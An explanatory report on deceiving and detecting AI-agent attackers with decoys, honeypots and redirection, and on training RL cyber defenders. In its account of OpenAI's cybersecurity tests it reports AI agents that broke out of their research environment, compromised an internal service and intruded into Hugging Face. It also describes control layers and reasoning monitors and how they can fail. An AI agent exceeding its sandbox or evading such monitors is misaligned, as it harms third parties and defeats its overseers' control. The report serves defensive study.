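Walter, Ferguson-Walter and Ridley (2021), in *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense*, tested deception against attack policies on a simulated nine-machine network. They added either simple decoys, which an attacker can see but never take over, or *honeypots*, fake machines that an attacker can take over and which contain more fake credentials. An attacker trained with a deep Q-network took over the whole real network in 58.6% of episodes with decoys and 18.7% with honeypots. Placing them near the attacker's starting point worked better than placing them near the target.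 One hand-written attacker, which always tried any credential it found, never took over the whole network.

An attacker that chose valid actions at random did as well as the trained one, with 59.1% and 18.9%. The decoys therefore worked by adding dead ends, and the trained policy had learned little that helped it avoid them. The simulator also subtracted 100 points whenever an attacker first touched a decoy, a warning that a real intruder would not get. But no simulated defender responded to the alarms, so the experiment left out probably the main benefit of decoys.

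Language-model agents can ignore a decoy if they find something better. In a small trial by Ghifiardi, with one session per setting, a model with 9.7 billion parameters never touched the decoys placed beside the leaked key. It took the key and exported the records in six requests. Ghifiardi then put a fake key where the real one had been. In 19 of 20 sessions, the smaller model used the fake key and the system blocked it. The fake key prevented no additional thefts, since removing the real one had already stopped them all, but it identified the attacker.

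*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that goes further and moves the attacker to a copy of the application. Before an attack, a language model reads the application's source code, marks the parts most at risk and plans decoys. During the attack, if a client uses a decoy or sends a suspicious request to a marked part, ordinary software from then on redirects all of that client's requests to an isolated copy with a fake secret. The table shows how many real applications the attackers compromised, with one run per task. ARTEX, the free attack tool, ran on a DeepSeek model.

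| Attacker and tasks | No defence | Decoys planned in advance | With further rules and a model adding decoys during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the 40 tasks in the second row have no valid run with the planned decoys. On the 30 tasks that have a valid run and that ARTEX had solved without a defence, the true rate of compromise could still be as high as 11.6%. The 20 new tasks are better evidence because Roh and colleagues had not used them to design the defence.

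ARTEX's exploits often worked against the copy instead of the original. With the planned decoys, this happened in 14 of the 40 tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. Across all the defended runs, ARTEX also reported a planted secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks, while Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted one. A false success can end an agent's search, whereas a blocked agent may try another route.

Roh and colleagues did not compare this defence with simply blocking the same clients, so the decoys may account for only part of its effect. In 28 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs with planned decoys, the system detected the attacker through a suspicious request to a marked part of the application, not through a decoy. The system also relied on all of an attacker's requests coming from one identifiable client, so an attacker who kept changing addresses could start afresh each time.

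Other designs leave the real target reachable and rely on the agent choosing the bait, with mixed results. Roh and colleagues cite AgentSnare, which reported no compromise of the real target on 15 tasks, and AgentTrap, which reduced attackers' success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%.

Decoys become less dependable when the legitimate users are agents too. In another of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent already had the correct key but chose to use a fake one it found, so the system blocked the agent. Ghifiardi therefore recommends temporary blocks, such as the 15-minute ones used in the experiments. Permanent blocks would risk locking a company's own agents out of its cloud.

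### Detecting and reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

Monitoring helps only if it separates an attack from ordinary noise and someone acts on the result. According to *SEC536*, a course page from the security training organisation SANS, the early probes in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face were each too minor to trigger an escalation. The company, which uses a language model to sort its security alerts, says it discovered the intrusion by connecting several signals. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, and it has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

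Investigators then used language-model agents to work out what the attacking agents had done. From the attack log, the investigators' agents built a timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from distractions. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. According to a later account quoted by Schneier, some of the records came from an outside machine the attacking agents had used as a base. The investigators had recovered these records while stopping the intrusion, and a language model helped them decipher most of the encrypted material.

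Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models. The analysis required sending them large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they did not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

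The same filters stop some attackers, so removing them for everyone would be a poor solution. Anthropic runs a programme that gives approved security professionals fewer restrictions, but a company under attack may not have time to apply. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends testing an open-weight model in advance. It also warns that models can invent evidence, so investigators should check reconstructed files against clean copies of the system before relying on the reconstructions.

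Agents leave some distinctive traces. Elastic, a company that sells detection software, says they may repeat actions that have already succeeded, or follow skilful steps with malformed commands. It suggests using these traces only as supporting evidence and basing alerts on outcomes, such as a program collecting credentials or contacting an unusual address. Elastic demonstrated this approach by replaying the intrusion with mock data, which did not measure how many attacks the approach would miss.

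A system can respond quickly once it has recognised an intruder. In a test on a machine in Google's cloud, Ghifiardi connected a decoy's alarm to a service's access control. The service refused the attacker's valid key about 0.3 seconds after the attacker began logging in to the decoy, while another client completed all 100 of its requests. This was a single test with a scripted attacker instead of an agent, and it blocked access to one application rather than revoking cloud permissions.

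### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion but did not fully act on them. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning in its research environment. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and let the test continue. In early July they found that agents had compromised an internal service. Staff took the service offline and fixed several weaknesses. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the events that led to the intrusion began the next day.

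In its August report, OpenAI concludes that no single control is reliable enough and that defences must be independent. If an agent has a 10% chance of getting past each of three independent layers, it has a 0.1% chance of getting past all three, but that chance rises to 10% if the same flaw defeats every layer.

OpenAI now requires high-risk tests to run in stronger sandboxes, with separate layers of network controls around the sandbox and the wider group of machines. It has restricted outbound connections, including indirect ones through shared services, and is adding decoys as tripwires. It is also building tools to stop every test of a given type at once. Staff who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

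OpenAI also now automatically monitors models' written reasoning in more of its training and tests. It estimates that the current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also estimates that a separate model, which reviews risky actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records it tested. Both estimates are OpenAI's own and concern an incident it already understood, so the systems may do worse on a new kind of attack.

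### Defenders trained by reinforcement learning

Many companies already automate part of their response with fixed rules, such as isolating a machine after a particular alert. An RL agent could in principle learn when each response is worth the disruption. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) know of no defender trained this way in production use. The evidence on such defenders comes almost entirely from simulators and small test networks.

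The best-known tests are the CAGE challenges, public contests in which researchers submit defenders for a simulated network. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) explains that the first two used a small company network and the third a network of drones. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) describes the fourth, in which a team of defenders protects several network zones while simulated employees work in them. The defenders can remove an intruder, restore a machine, block traffic between zones or set up decoys.

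Trained defenders did well in the early contests. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a winning entry lost an average of 8.1 points over 100 steps against an attacker that headed straight for the target, and 4.6 against one that explored the network. For comparison, a defender lost 10 points for each step that the most important server stayed compromised. But the contestants could train against the same attackers that the organisers used for scoring. According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), the winner of the first challenge trained one policy for each of these two attackers and a third to choose between them.

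A defender trained with RL treats the attacker as part of its environment, so it learns the best response to that attacker's habits. Suppose a defender can watch only one of two routes, and the simulated attacker takes the first in 90% of episodes. The policy with the highest reward always watches the first route. It catches 90% of the simulated attacks, but never catches an attacker who always takes the second. A defender that picked a route at random in each episode would catch only half of the attacks on average, but that rate would hold whichever route the attacker took.

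In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), a defender that chose between specialised policies faced a slower attacker, picked the policy meant for the direct attacker, and did very badly. In the same study, a defender trained against both standard attackers did slightly better against the exploring attacker than a defender trained only against that one. Training against varied attackers therefore need not worsen performance against familiar ones.

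Rice and colleagues tested the two main published defenders from the fourth challenge, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, against a new hand-written attacker that gained full control faster and spent more time causing damage. Average losses rose about sixfold, from 187 to 1,116 points for KEEP and from 136 to 843 for H-MARL. Losses would have risen somewhat for any defender, because the new attacker did more harm with each machine it held. Training a defender against the new attacker would show how much of the rise was due to poor generalisation. In *Trident* (2026), four published defenders also lost on average more than seven times as much as usual against a new attacker.

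Even scores against the standard attacker are hard to interpret. The simulator deducts one point each time a defender orders a machine restored, a penalty missing from the challenge's published reward tables. This penalty accounted for 40 of the 51 points by which H-MARL led KEEP, so most of the lead came from ordering fewer restorations. Two runs of the same policy on the same set of networks could also differ by up to 14.9 points by chance, while the first two places in the contest were less than five points apart.

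Better training environments could address some of these problems. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, which draws on a November 2025 workshop with 25 specialists, recommends using simulated attackers that vary and change their strategy, and training attackers and defenders against each other where possible. It also suggests using language-model agents as attackers. In the two-route example, an attacker that learned from its failures would soon switch to the unwatched route, so the defender could no longer rely on a single habit.

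The same paper calls for realistic simulated users, since a defender trained without them may learn to stop attacks by cutting off legitimate traffic. It warns against giving the defender information that no real monitoring tool could provide, such as a reliable list of compromised machines. Simulators should also account for how long actions take and let attackers and defenders act at the same time.

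These recommendations rest mainly on the participants' experience, not on a comparison of defenders trained with and without them. The paper cites one attempt, in a programme supported by the British defence laboratory Dstl, to move a defender from a simulator to a real system. The attempt had some success, but only after a great deal of engineering work.
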